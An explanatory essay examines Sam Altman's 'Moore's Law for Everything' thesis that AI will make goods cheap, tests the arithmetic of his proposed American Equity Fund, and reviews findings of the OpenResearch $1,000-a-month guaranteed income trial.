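# Sam Altman's "Moore's Law for Everything" and the American Equity Fund proposal

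## Will AI make most goods and services cheap, as Altman argued in 2021?

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman (2021) predicted that artificial intelligence would lower the price of labor, and therefore of most goods and services. He also proposed a way to share the wealth he expected to result. Altman was, and still is, the chief executive of OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2015. He previously ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. The essay was published on 16 March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

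Altman's title refers to Moore's law, the observation that for decades computer chips became about twice as powerful for the same price every two years. He wanted housing, education, food and clothing to get cheaper at the same rate.

People earn income from labor, as wages and salaries, or from capital, which is the things they own. Shares pay dividends, land earns rent, and both can gain in value. Most households live mainly on wages. When a machine replaces a worker, the money that used to be a wage goes to the machine's owner instead. One much-discussed response is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions. Altman proposed the American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and owners of private land each year and make a yearly payment to every adult citizen in cash and company shares.

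### The argument

Altman defined wealth as buying power, which grows when people have more money or when prices fall. He preferred falling prices because everyone gains from them. Televisions, computers and entertainment had already become cheaper in the United States, while housing, health care and higher education had become much more expensive. He thought redistribution alone would fail if those costs kept rising.

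The deflation thesis is that AI will make most goods and services much cheaper by making labor cheap. As software that can think and learn takes over more work, the price of many kinds of labor falls toward zero. Altman argued that labor is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain, so each level gets cheaper and passes the saving on to the next.

Altman gives the example of a house that robots build on land the buyer already owns, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on site. The house would cost about as much as renting the robots, and the rent would also fall if other robots built those robots.

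If goods get cheaper because labor does, workers' pay falls too. A worker who earns $20 an hour works twelve minutes to buy a $4 loaf of bread. If the wage and the price both halve, the loaf still takes twelve minutes of work. The gain goes to the owners of robots, land and shares, whose income doesn't come from wages. Altman expected power to move from labor to capital, and warned that without new policy "most people will end up worse off than they are today." His plan therefore depends on the fund as well as on cheap goods, and he counted on falling prices to make the fund's payments go further.

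### What happens if only some prices fall

Altman asked readers to imagine a world in which everything became half as expensive every two years for decades. He gave no date and called the idea a rallying cry, so it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast.

Prices that halve every two years fall by about 29% a year. After ten years they have halved five times, to 1/32 of their original level, so goods that cost a household $100 today would cost about $3. If only half of that spending became cheaper at this rate, that half would fall from $50 to $1.56 while the other half stayed at $50, for a total of $51.56.

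| Price changes over ten years | Cost of a budget that began at $100 |
|---|---|
| Everything halves every two years | $3.13 |
| Half the budget halves every two years, the rest stays the same | $51.56 |
| Half the budget halves every four years, the rest stays the same | $58.84 |
| Half the budget halves every two years, the rest rises 2% a year | $62.51 |

A fall of 48% in ten years would still be extraordinary. But the half of the original spending that AI didn't make cheaper would now be 97% of the household's spending, and a second decade of halving would save only another $1.51. How fast prices fall matters much less than how much of the household's spending they fall on. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, the household would spend about $7 more, while the goods and services that AI didn't make cheaper would cost it $50.

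The last row of the table shows a mild case of cost disease, the economist William Baumol's finding that services whose productivity hardly grows become more expensive relative to everything else. A factory that doubles its output per worker can afford to raise wages. A barber cuts hair no faster than before, but the barbershop must also raise wages or lose its barbers to the factory, so the price of a haircut goes up.

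Altman heard this objection in person at a seminar held by the Centre for the Governance of AI in early 2022. According to the transcript, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek, who was chairing, asked what it would take to neutralize cost disease so that Moore's law could apply to everything. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, replied that the technology for cutting hair has probably not changed in 300 years. He called that a silly example, but he expected health care and education to lag behind computing as well, because they involve so much labor and human contact. He also did not read the essay literally, and thought Altman could claim victory if productivity doubled every four years in half the economy, which on the table's assumptions is the case of the $58.84 household.

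Gale also worried that the change might come too fast. Drivers could move into other jobs if driverless cars arrived over many years, but every driver would lose work at once if they arrived overnight.

Baumol's cost disease depends on wages rising somewhere in the economy. If AI pushed pay down across the whole economy, displaced workers would crowd into hairdressing and haircuts would get cheaper too. That would support Altman's case, but the lower prices would come from lower pay. Cost disease is strongest in the middle case, where AI does a lot of the work and the people doing the rest remain scarce.

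Altman made a narrower claim at the seminar than in the essay. He expected the "price of intelligence", meaning what someone pays for a task that takes a lot of thinking, to halve every two years or every 18 months. He asked the audience to take his technological predictions seriously but said his "economic and policy predictions are probably bad". When a listener asked whether products would end up free, he replied that people would still pay for status and exclusivity. Goods that people want because others can't have them will therefore not follow Moore's law, and neither will anything else whose cost has little to do with thinking. His claim fits a legal opinion, which is almost entirely thinking, better than a house, whose cost comes mostly from other things.

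### Houses, land and permits

In *Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train* (2022), Dave Karpf, a scholar of the internet and politics, disputed the essay's central premise. He argued that labor is not what makes housing, health care or college expensive. City homes cost so much, he wrote, because of zoning rules, short-term rentals and rich people who buy property as an investment, and tuition kept rising although professors' salaries did not. He compared Altman's promise to one from the 1990s, when the entrepreneur Jim Clark set out to remake American health care with a company called Healtheon, which survives as the website WebMD. Karpf also thought Moore's law was a strange basis for the essay, because processors no longer improve at the old rate and the law is now, in his view, an article of faith.

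Some of Karpf's criticism misses Altman's point. Altman's claim was about the whole supply chain, and prices include the pay of nurses, billing clerks and sawmill workers, so professors' salaries don't settle the question. On housing, though, Karpf's argument is stronger than Altman's. In Altman's example, robots build a house on "land you already own," which leaves out the price of the land.

Elsewhere in the essay, Altman assumed that privately held land in the United States, worth about $30 trillion, would roughly double in value over the next decade. He expected it to rise somewhat faster than in the past because he considered land one of the few truly finite assets. That increase could cancel out the savings from cheap robot-built houses. For example, if a $400,000 home's price is split equally between building and land, and the building's price halves every two years while the land's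 doubles over ten, then after a decade the building will cost $6,250 and the land $400,000, for a total of $406,250.

Where land is a fifth of the price, the same calculation gives a home that costs $170,000, a fall of more than half. So the thesis could hold in a small town in Ohio but fail in San Francisco, where people complain most about housing. Altman's answer was to tax land. He guessed that his taxes would lower land values by about 15%, which he welcomed because it would make land easier to get. That would bring the $400,000 home down to about $346,000, but the owner would also have to pay the tax every year.

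Permission to build or operate can be as scarce as land. In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado asked what holds back the American economy, sector by sector. He found that housing is held back by land-use policy, which local people fight over face to face, and energy by the years of permits, lawsuits and public opposition that every pipeline or solar farm faces. In transportation, he pointed to rules such as the ban on supersonic flight over land, and to the government's resistance to cutting freight-train crews by even one person. In medicine, he pointed to clinical trials, whose cost had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of the industry's own dysfunction. Better software fixes none of these problems. The internet had not displaced real estate agents, who in 2023 still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes. Dourado was sure AI would upend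 the media, but the media make up perhaps 2% of the world economy.

He admitted that he could be wrong. As a teenager he watched a jerky clip of a surfer over a dial-up modem and concluded that online video would never work. He noted that he would have been right if he had said only that online video would never add much to economic growth.

On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Heretical thoughts on AI*, one commenter objected that local opposition and heavy regulation matter when the economy grows by 2% or 3% a year but probably won't at 20% or 30%. This assumes that the economy can grow that fast while permit requirements remain, which Dourado doubts. Another commenter suggested that language models could write letters in support of new buildings and make the case for better laws, but conceded that opponents would have the same tools. On LessWrong, a reply to *Heretical thoughts on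 AI by Eli Dourado* proposed that growth could come from computing even if none of his big sectors grew. That may well be true, but it does less to support Altman's claim about falling prices, because a boom in chips does not lower rents.

### The technical forecasts

Altman asked people to judge him on his technology predictions, and these have been good except for the order in which advances arrived. In March 2021 he predicted that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. Well before that deadline, chatbots were doing both. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by March 2026 he was describing entrepreneurs in India who tried to build companies with no employees, using AI to write software, handle legal work and answer customers.

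Altman forecast that AI would do assembly-line work and perhaps provide companionship in the next decade, and would make new scientific discoveries only in the decades after that. The discoveries came much sooner. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) point to AlphaFold, an AI system for protein research, and to the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000.

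Robotics has lagged behind AI that does cognitive work. In January 2026 Altman still spoke of robotics as something that looked likely to happen soon. Two months later, as Lichtenberg reported, OpenAI was working with North American building trades unions to train more skilled construction workers, because it needs people to build its data centers. This lag matters a good deal for prices, because the robot-built house depends on cheap physical work, and cognitive work got cheap first.

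Karpf's doubts about the technology have held up poorly. He wrote in 2022 that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, was useful only as material for think-pieces about GPT-3. His hunch that institutions would adopt AI slowly has held up better. Carollo and colleagues found that AI use was growing rapidly among both consumers and firms by mid-2026, but that most firms still used it lightly or not at all.

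### Prices since 2021

The price of intelligence has fallen far faster than Altman predicted at the seminar. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. At 13-fold a year, the price falls 169-fold in two years, compared with twofold under Moore's law. Altman himself put the fall at about tenfold every 12 months in *Three Observations*, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted.

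Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for finished work. One reader of their article pointed out that a usable result also needs retries, checks and human sign-off, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the drop comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. Both points are fair, but neither is likely to make the 169-fold fall small.

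Shoppers have not yet seen the broad fall in prices that Altman predicted. American consumer prices rose 22.0% over the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026). That period began seven months after the essay was published.

The overall price index is an imprecise test because the Federal Reserve aims for prices to rise by 2% a year and can counteract a general fall even while technology makes production cheaper. Relative prices are more informative, especially in the fields Altman singled out. In the twelve months to December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded price rises of 3.2% for both shelter and medical care, against 2.7% overall. In October 2026, medical care and education, the category that includes tuition, rose again, while communication was among the few major categories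 to get cheaper (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Altman complained about the same split in 2021. The gap between inflation in shelter and medical care and overall inflation is only half a percentage point a year, but AI has yet to close it.

If anything, AI has so far pushed prices up. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centers had made memory chips more expensive. Software prices also rose, perhaps partly because of added AI features, and together the increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) puts spending on data centers and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year. This demand came when the economy was already at full employment and inflation was above the Fed's target, so it pushes up interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Furman believes AI is beginning to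 raise productivity a little, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large".

Altman still holds this thesis as firmly as before. At a town hall in January 2026, he said AI would be "massively deflationary" and make things "radically cheaper" unless governments got the policy badly wrong (Tangermann, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation*). Tangermann, a journalist, replied that AI was nowhere near efficient enough to offset inflation, and noted that the Fed had just held interest rates steady because inflation was still "elevated". In March, Altman spoke of a "forever deflationary world" in which GDP might plummet. In April, Fed economists warned of nearly the opposite, that AI hype was overheating the economy whether or not the technology ever delivered what was promised (Angelo, 2026, *‘Inflationary surge’: Fed economists warn AI hype is overheating the economy*). The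 Fed raised rates in September, and prices rose another 0.4% in October, more than analysts had expected (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*).

Five years is early to judge a thesis about decades, and few of these economists expect AI to stay unimportant. Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting productivity gains are likely and could eventually ease inflation. The size of the gains is less certain. The failure of a small rubber seal, the O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and economists sometimes use it to explain how the weakest part of production limits the whole, however good the other parts become. The economist Charles Jones reasons this way in a paper summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), where a calculation covering all cognitive labor gives a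 19% rise in GDP, spread over a few decades. By contrast, at the 2022 seminar Korinek translated Altman's halving of prices into an economy that doubles in size every two years.

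## How would the American Equity Fund work, and could it pay $13,500 a year?

If AI moves income from workers to owners, one response is to make everyone an owner. Altman designed the American Equity Fund to do that. He offered it as a conversation starter and left some numbers unspecified, but he gave enough detail to test the proposal.

### The design

Under a share levy, every company above a certain valuation, which Altman did not specify, would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of its market value each year. Companies could issue new shares for this, so they would need no cash. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value each year in dollars. Citizens over 18 would receive a yearly payment of cash and shares to use as they liked.

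A tax on listed companies alone would give companies a reason to stay private. Altman would therefore include private companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue and let the shares they owe the fund accumulate for a limited number of years, until they went public. A company that stayed private for a long time could pay in cash. To stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving abroad, he suggested a test based on how much of their revenue comes from America.

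Someone would also have to estimate what land is worth without the buildings on it. Altman suggested using either federal assessors or the local governments that already value property for their own taxes. If sale prices in an area differed too much from the local estimates, officials would reassess every other property there. If land were too hard to value separately, the government could tax land and buildings together at a lower rate.

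Voters might keep raising their own payments, so Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the range of tax rates. He would also bar people from selling their future payments or borrowing against them. The rates would start low and reach 2.5% only after GDP had grown 50% from when the law passed.

If the deflation thesis came true, that last condition might never be met, and the full rate would never take effect. Altman noted that the economy had taken 13 years to grow 50% to its 2019 level, which is true only of GDP before adjusting for inflation. On that measure, rising prices count toward the target, and falling prices could make GDP stall even as the country grew richer. Inflation-adjusted GDP would avoid this problem, but it grows more slowly. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, use a labor market condition instead.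 In their model, the best time to start taxing AI is when people who do cognitive work begin to consider switching to manual jobs.

### Why land and shares

The land value tax goes back to Henry George, a late nineteenth-century American political economist. A city plot becomes more valuable because of the trains, restaurants and employers around it, which the landowner did not provide. Like George, Altman thought it fair for the owner to share that gain with everyone else.

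Economists also like the tax because it doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas taxing wages may lead people to work less and taxing factories may lead companies to build fewer of them. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, class income from land as a rent, a return beyond what is needed to get someone to supply the asset. They recommend taxing rents wherever governments can identify them. Altman's fallback of taxing land and buildings together would lose part of this advantage, because an owner who added a floor would owe more.

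Altman preferred taxing shares to taxing profits because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them offshore. Saez and Zucman (2021) also point out in *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* that Amazon and Tesla became enormously valuable before they made large profits, so a tax on market value would have reached them sooner. Altman also thought that people who owned part of Amazon would want it to do well.

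### The $13,500 sum

In 2021, Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. If both doubled in ten years, they would be worth $160 trillion, or $136 trillion after subtracting 15% for the effect of the new taxes. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, close to Altman's figure of about $13,500. Of the $13,600, $8,500 would come from companies in shares and $5,100 from landowners in cash.

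The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in taxes and other receipts in the 2025 fiscal year, and the fund would need additional revenue equal to about two thirds of that. Altman hoped his two taxes would eventually allow the government to cut many others. But his calculation assumes that all the money they raise goes to citizens, which leaves nothing to replace the taxes he would cut.

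Doubling in ten years requires growth of 7.2% a year. Listed American companies have kept up that pace so far. They were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025, about where steady growth at that rate from $50 trillion would have put them. Growth in land values is harder to check because buyers usually pay a single price for a plot and any buildings on it.

Altman's calculation includes all companies, although the tax would exempt smaller ones. If the exempt companies held a tenth of the total value, each payment would fall by about $850. He also divided the money among all adults, although only citizens would qualify. Correcting that would raise the payment a little.

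### How far prices would fall

Altman called the 15% drop in value a reasonable assumption but did not explain where it came from. Economists call this kind of drop tax capitalization and have a standard way to estimate it. It happens because buyers pay less for an asset that is taxed every year.

In the simplest model, an asset's price is its yearly income divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is the rate at which the income grows. If r − g is 4%, an asset that earns $4 a year is worth $100. A yearly tax t on the asset's value changes the divisor to (r − g + t). If t is 2.5%, the price falls to $4 divided by 0.065, or $61.54. Someone who buys at that price pays $1.54 in tax the first year and keeps $2.46, which is again 4% of the price.

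That is a fall of 38%. Applied to Altman's $160 trillion, it leaves $98.5 trillion to tax and a payment of about $9,850.

| r − g | Years of income a buyer pays for, before the tax | Fall in price | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7 | 15% | $13,600 |
| 8% | 12.5 | 24% | $12,190 |
| 4% | 25 | 38% | $9,850 |
| 3% | 33 | 45% | $8,730 |

Altman's estimate of a 15% fall in prices would be right if investors paid only seven times annual income for a company or a piece of land. They pay far more than that for most American shares, and Saez and Zucman's example assumes annual income of 4% of the price, which means investors pay 25 times annual income. Altman also expected prices to recover within a few years. If they grew 7.2% a year, they would recover from a 15% fall in a little over two years and from a 38% fall in about seven.

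The model crudely assumes that income grows at one rate forever and that the tax changes neither the income nor the return investors want. Prices would fall less if other taxes were cut, and more if investment weakened. Phasing the tax in would make the initial drop smaller. If nothing were due for 13 years and the full 2.5% then began, prices would drop by about 23% when the law passed, and the shortfall would reach the full 38% when the tax started. Still, $9,850 is a better guess than $13,500, and it would give a couple nearly $20,000 a year.

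People who own shares and land when the law passes would bear this loss. Anyone who buys later would pay the lower price and earn a normal return. Korinek and Lockwood note that a surprise tax on existing wealth is efficient in theory, because nobody can go back and save less. They also note that owners may see it as expropriation and fear another such tax.

The share levy would also dilute existing owners, who would keep 97.5% of their stake each year. They would have 78% of it left after ten years (0.975¹⁰) and less than half after 28. This dilution is how they would pay the levy, so it isn't a loss on top of the fall in share price. Their holdings could still gain value. If the company doubled in value over ten years, the remaining 78% would be worth 55% more than the original stake. Altman therefore wanted the rate to stay well below companies' average growth.

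### Ways around the taxes

At the 2022 seminar, Gale said he loved the idea of making everybody an owner but worried about collecting the tax. If the government taxed companies and land, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts (GovAI). A tax on all wealth would prevent this, but officials would then have to estimate the value of assets that nobody is selling every year.

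Altman replied that he had chosen companies and land because he expected the great fortunes to grow there. If a rich person buys a boat, he said, it "won't go up in value, it won't compound". His argument is weaker for bonds and foreign shares, which do compound. Saez and Zucman acknowledge that a tax on shares would encourage companies to borrow instead of issuing shares, and suggest taxing corporate bonds too. However, an investor can sell shares to buy gold only if someone else buys the shares, so the company remains taxable, though at a lower price. That reduction is the tax capitalization already counted above.

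Valuing companies is less of a problem than Gale feared because, as Saez and Zucman point out, a company that pays in shares hands over the right fraction of itself whatever the shares are worth. But landowners would have to pay in cash, based on an assessor's estimate, and a retired couple in a valuable house may not have enough.

Robert Long, in the seminar audience, asked how the revenue test could be simple, and who would calculate what percentage of Alphabet's revenue comes from America. Altman said companies already report revenue by region. He hoped for one worldwide tax rate, so that nobody would gain by moving, but admitted this was probably unrealistic. Gale thought the international problems were solvable, because the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income (GovAI).

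A pass-or-fail test would encourage companies to stay just below the threshold. Saez and Zucman would instead charge foreign companies in proportion to their sales in the taxing country. At Altman's rate, a foreign company with a fifth of its sales in America would owe 0.5% of its value a year.

Altman saw a larger problem, which is that the levy would give companies a reason to pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. If a company keeps $100 of profit, its market value rises and the levy applies to that $100 every year, taking about $22 in a decade. A shareholder who receives the $100 can put it somewhere the levy doesn't apply. If investors want an 8% return from a new factory, it would have to earn about 10.5% with the levy. Altman offered no remedy, although the fund's payments depend on companies continuing to grow.

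### Shares or cash

The researcher Ben Garfinkel asked at the seminar why the fund should give people shares instead of taxing capital and paying out cash. Gale thought the choice would make little difference at first. His impression was that people are more likely to hold on to shares than to save cash, so over ten or twenty years many families could build up some wealth (GovAI). Altman said that if Amazon rose 25%, people who had been given one share of it would be delighted, while those who had been given $3,000 in cash instead would resent Jeff Bezos for getting richer.

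Neither of them cited evidence, and both answers depend on people keeping their shares. Altman's ban covers only future payments, so citizens could sell their shares once they received them, and people who were short of rent money would have to. Most of the buyers would be people with money to spare, so ownership would gradually return to them.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that people should not be able to transfer their holdings in such a scheme, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. A ban on sales would keep ownership spread out, but it would conflict with Altman's wish to let people use the money however they wanted, because they couldn't sell their shares to buy things like groceries.

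The levy repeats every year, so anyone who sells this year's shares gets more next year. The fund would give that person a basic income that rises and falls with the stock market. To reach $13,500, the fund must give away everything it collects each year, so it would never build up holdings. The public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed in 2026 would instead invest and pay out the returns, according to Fortune (2026).

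### Other share levies

Saez and Zucman proposed a similar tax at a far lower rate. Listed and large private companies based in the G20 countries would pay 0.2% of their value each year, in cash or in new shares that governments would resell. They estimated that the tax would raise about $180 billion a year and lower share prices by 5%. They compared it to mutual fund fees, which averaged about 0.5% of assets.

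Altman's rate is 12.5 times that of the G20 tax. Over ten years, the G20 tax would take 2% of a company, while Altman's levy would take 22%. Saez and Zucman thought the market could easily absorb 0.2% in new shares a year. On Altman's figures, companies would issue about $2.1 trillion in new shares a year, and if most recipients sold, investors would have to find that much money to buy them.

Sweden considered a more ambitious plan in the 1970s, when Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the country's main trade union confederation, proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to wage-earner funds under union control. Employers fought the plan as a union takeover of industry. In 1983 parliament passed a much weaker version, in which the funds bought shares on the market with money from taxes on profits and payrolls. A center-right government abolished the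 funds in the early 1990s. Altman's levy would give shares to individuals, which might make it more popular. But unlike Meidner's plan, it would also take shares from companies that make no profit.

Recent proposals about AI have revived the idea. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Garman in which large firms would transfer part of their market value to a public fund, and everyone would receive an equal number of its "supershares". *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a narrower plan by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to give the public a stake in generative AI companies through equity taxes.

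### Taxing capital when AI replaces labor

Economists often advise governments not to tax the normal return on capital, which is the return savers need before they will invest. In Korinek and Lockwood's formal model, the government can replace a tax on capital income with a tax on spending that raises the same money without making anyone worse off, because saving is no longer penalized. They stand by this advice even if AI makes wages unimportant, as long as people still do the consuming. Taxes on capital would then help only where spending taxes fell short.

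Their advice changes if AI systems come to own most capital and put the returns into more AI. There would be too little human spending to tax, so the government would have to tax the capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. That is above Altman's 2.5%, but the model assumes a very different economy from the one he described.

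Korinek and Lockwood are more favorable to public stakes in AI companies and to spreading shares widely. Such holdings work as insurance, since they pay little if AI stalls and a lot if it transforms the economy. Altman's fund would give people the same protection, but its levy is annual, so it would also fall on companies' future investments.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell wants to tax capital much more aggressively. Until now, adding machines has made workers more valuable, which kept the gap between capital owners and workers from growing indefinitely. Once machines can do all the work, adding more will no longer have that effect. Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide tax with higher rates for the rich would be nearly the only way to limit inequality, though they accept that it would slow growth. They also expect capital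 to escape national taxes faster as returns rise. An investor who sends all new investment abroad needs about a decade to hold twice as much there as at home if returns are 5%, but only a year if they are 100%.

Albrecht (2026) replied to them in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, arguing that such a tax would hurt workers before that future arrives. Suppose savers insist on 4% after tax. With a 2.5% levy, a new warehouse has to earn 6.5%, so nobody builds one that would earn 5%. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax doesn't solve this, because savers can still spend their money instead of investing it.

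Albrecht's argument is strongest for assets that people have to keep building. If the supply of an asset is fixed, as with land, the tax lowers its price and the owner pays. Companies fall in between. Part of a technology giant's market value comes from its market power, and the government could tax that part without discouraging much investment. Another part comes from data centers and research that investors will stop funding if the return is too low. The harm to wages would matter most in the early years, when Altman wanted payments to begin and most people would still live on their wages.

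The land tax avoids most of this trouble, but it could not support the fund on its own. Trammell and Patel estimate that land and other natural resources generate about 5% of all income worldwide. If the American share is similar, a 100% tax on that income in 2021 would have raised about $4,600 per adult.

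## What did the $1,000-a-month trial that Altman helped fund find?

Altman estimated that his fund could pay every adult about $13,500 a year. In a trial he helped pay for, 1,000 Americans received nearly that much, $1,000 a month, for three years with no conditions. The trial tested what people do with such a payment, but not the taxes or the shares in his plan.

### Origin and funding

In January 2016, five years before he wrote *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman announced as president of Y Combinator that its research arm would run a study of basic income. He expected technology to eliminate many traditional jobs while creating great wealth, and thought some form of basic income would eventually become national policy. According to OpenResearch's *Research organization with a startup mentality*, the research arm began in 2015 as YC Research, took the name OpenResearch in 2020 and is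 independent of Y Combinator. OpenResearch's research director, Elizabeth Rhodes, led the trial.

The project raised $60 million, including $14 million from Altman, according to press reports. The University of Toronto, where one of the lead researchers teaches, attributed $24 million of the total to OpenAI. The 19th, a nonprofit news site, instead reported that Altman and OpenAI together gave more than $24 million. The figures fit together if Altman gave $14 million and OpenAI about $10 million, in which case other donors would have supplied the remaining $36 million. The payments cost about $39.6 million, of which $36 million went to the people who got $1,000 a month and $3.6 million to a comparison group of 2,000 who got $50 a month. The other $20 million or so would have gone to things like staff and surveys.

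### How the trial worked

Two nonprofits made the payments from November 2020 to October 2023 in nine counties in northern Illinois and ten in north central Texas. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the participants as adults aged 21 to 40 with household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the $12,000 in yearly payments raised it by 40%. The organizers excluded people who received disability benefits or lived in subsidized housing, because they might have lost that support by taking the cash.

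Most participants answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. The organizers didn't mention $1,000 because they feared that people who missed out would be upset or stop answering surveys, according to *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). After 3,000 people had enrolled, a random draw gave each of them a one-in-three chance of receiving the $1,000. Because the draw was random, the researchers could compare those who received it with those who didn't to see what the extra money did.

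The $50 helped keep the comparison group in touch. Across both groups, 97% of participants answered the main survey after about 18 months, and 96% did so a year later. The researchers also used phone diaries, credit reports, blood tests and the wage records that employers file with the states. But they had sent about 1.1 million letters and received fewer than 40,000 responses. Miller and colleagues note that people who responded may be more trusting, or better at planning, than those who didn't.

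### Work and pay

Economic theory doesn't settle whether such payments reduce work. People with more money can afford to work less, but they can also afford to wait for a job that suits them and then stay in it. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a German trial of €1,200 a month, shows that employment could rise or fall in models of job search.

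It fell in Illinois and Texas. The table gives estimates from the January 2026 version of Vivalt and colleagues' paper, with 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Effect of the larger payment | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants employed | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Participant's weekly hours | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Weekly hours of participant and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 to −1.0 |
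| Participant's yearly wages | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |

Vivalt and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the payments reduced employment by 4.1 percentage points, about twice the effect first announced. The original abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), gave a fall of 2.0 percentage points in labor market participation and $1,500 a year in income. The new estimate combines surveys with employers' records, which seem to explain most of the change. The records alone show a fall of 6.6 points in employment, while the surveys still show only 2.3. Employers' records miss some contract and gig work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into such jobs.

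Recipients' income from wages and other sources, not counting the payments, fell by an estimated $1,800 or so a year, or 5.4%. Their partners cut back by about as much. For every extra dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less, leaving it about 72 cents better off.

Most of the change came from people leaving their main job or taking longer to find one. The average spell without work lasted 8.6 months instead of 7.8. Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or looking for work.

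Recipients' jobs were no better on average, although supporters of cash payments had hoped that a longer search would lead to better ones. The researchers could rule out a gain of more than 58 cents an hour. One recipient did tell them that she took a pay cut for an entry-level position with good prospects and was earning close to six figures two years later, The 19th reported. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who started one barely changed. People in their twenties cut their work most and may have studied more, but the increase in studying was too small to distinguish from chance.

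While the trial was still running, Gale told the 2022 seminar that a basic income might cause "a small reduction in the labour supply" (GovAI). He rejected the idea that people would drop out and listen to music all day. Most people did keep working, as he predicted, but Vivalt and colleagues call the reduction moderate, not small, and it looks larger once partners are included. Economists who forecast the results for the researchers were also fairly accurate about work, but they expected more improvement in wages and education than the trial found.

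### Health

Gale also thought that benefits such as having enough to eat would far outweigh any loss of work. In the first year, recipients did report less trouble affording food, and their stress fell by almost a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another. Miller and colleagues call that drop fairly large, although it is small compared with those differences. Both effects had faded by the second year. By the third, recipients reported slightly more stress than the comparison group, and the researchers could rule out even a very small improvement.

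The researchers suggest several possible reasons why the early relief faded. Some recipients had taken on higher rents and debt payments that became hard to keep up, relatives may have asked for a share of the money, and people may have worried about the payments ending. The first year also coincided with the worst disruption of the pandemic, so the payments might not bring even that early relief in ordinary times.

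Physical health did not improve either. Blood tests from 1,206 participants showed no clear gain in blood sugar, cholesterol or inflammation, although nurses took most of the samples in the months after the payments ended. The participants averaged 30 years old, and three years may be too short for better care to affect their health. Recipients spent about $20 more a month on medical care, and the share who visited an emergency department in a year rose by 2.6 percentage points, or about 11%. They may have been better able to afford care, but Miller and colleagues also found that they drank alcohol more often, which could have caused some of the visits. Miller advised governments that want better health to "start with the policies that are actually about health" (Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health*, 2024).

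### Spending, savings and family life

Recipients spent most of the money. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 38 to 50 cents of each dollar went to things people use up quickly, such as food, and 18 to 24 cents to longer-lasting goods. These estimates adjust for purchases people forgot to report. Before that adjustment, the surveys showed at least $300 a month in extra spending, most of it on housing, food and cars.

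Savings accounts grew by $1,000 to $2,300, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024), but recipients also borrowed more. The $36,000 in payments had an effect close to zero on net worth, which is what people own minus what they owe (Bartik and colleagues), though recipients lived somewhat better for three years. That fits Gale's doubts about people saving cash, but the trial could not show whether people would keep shares, because participants received none.

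Recipients were 11% more likely than the comparison group to change neighborhoods, and more of them paid for their own housing instead of living with family or friends (Urban Labs). Vivalt and colleagues found no effect on marriage or divorce.

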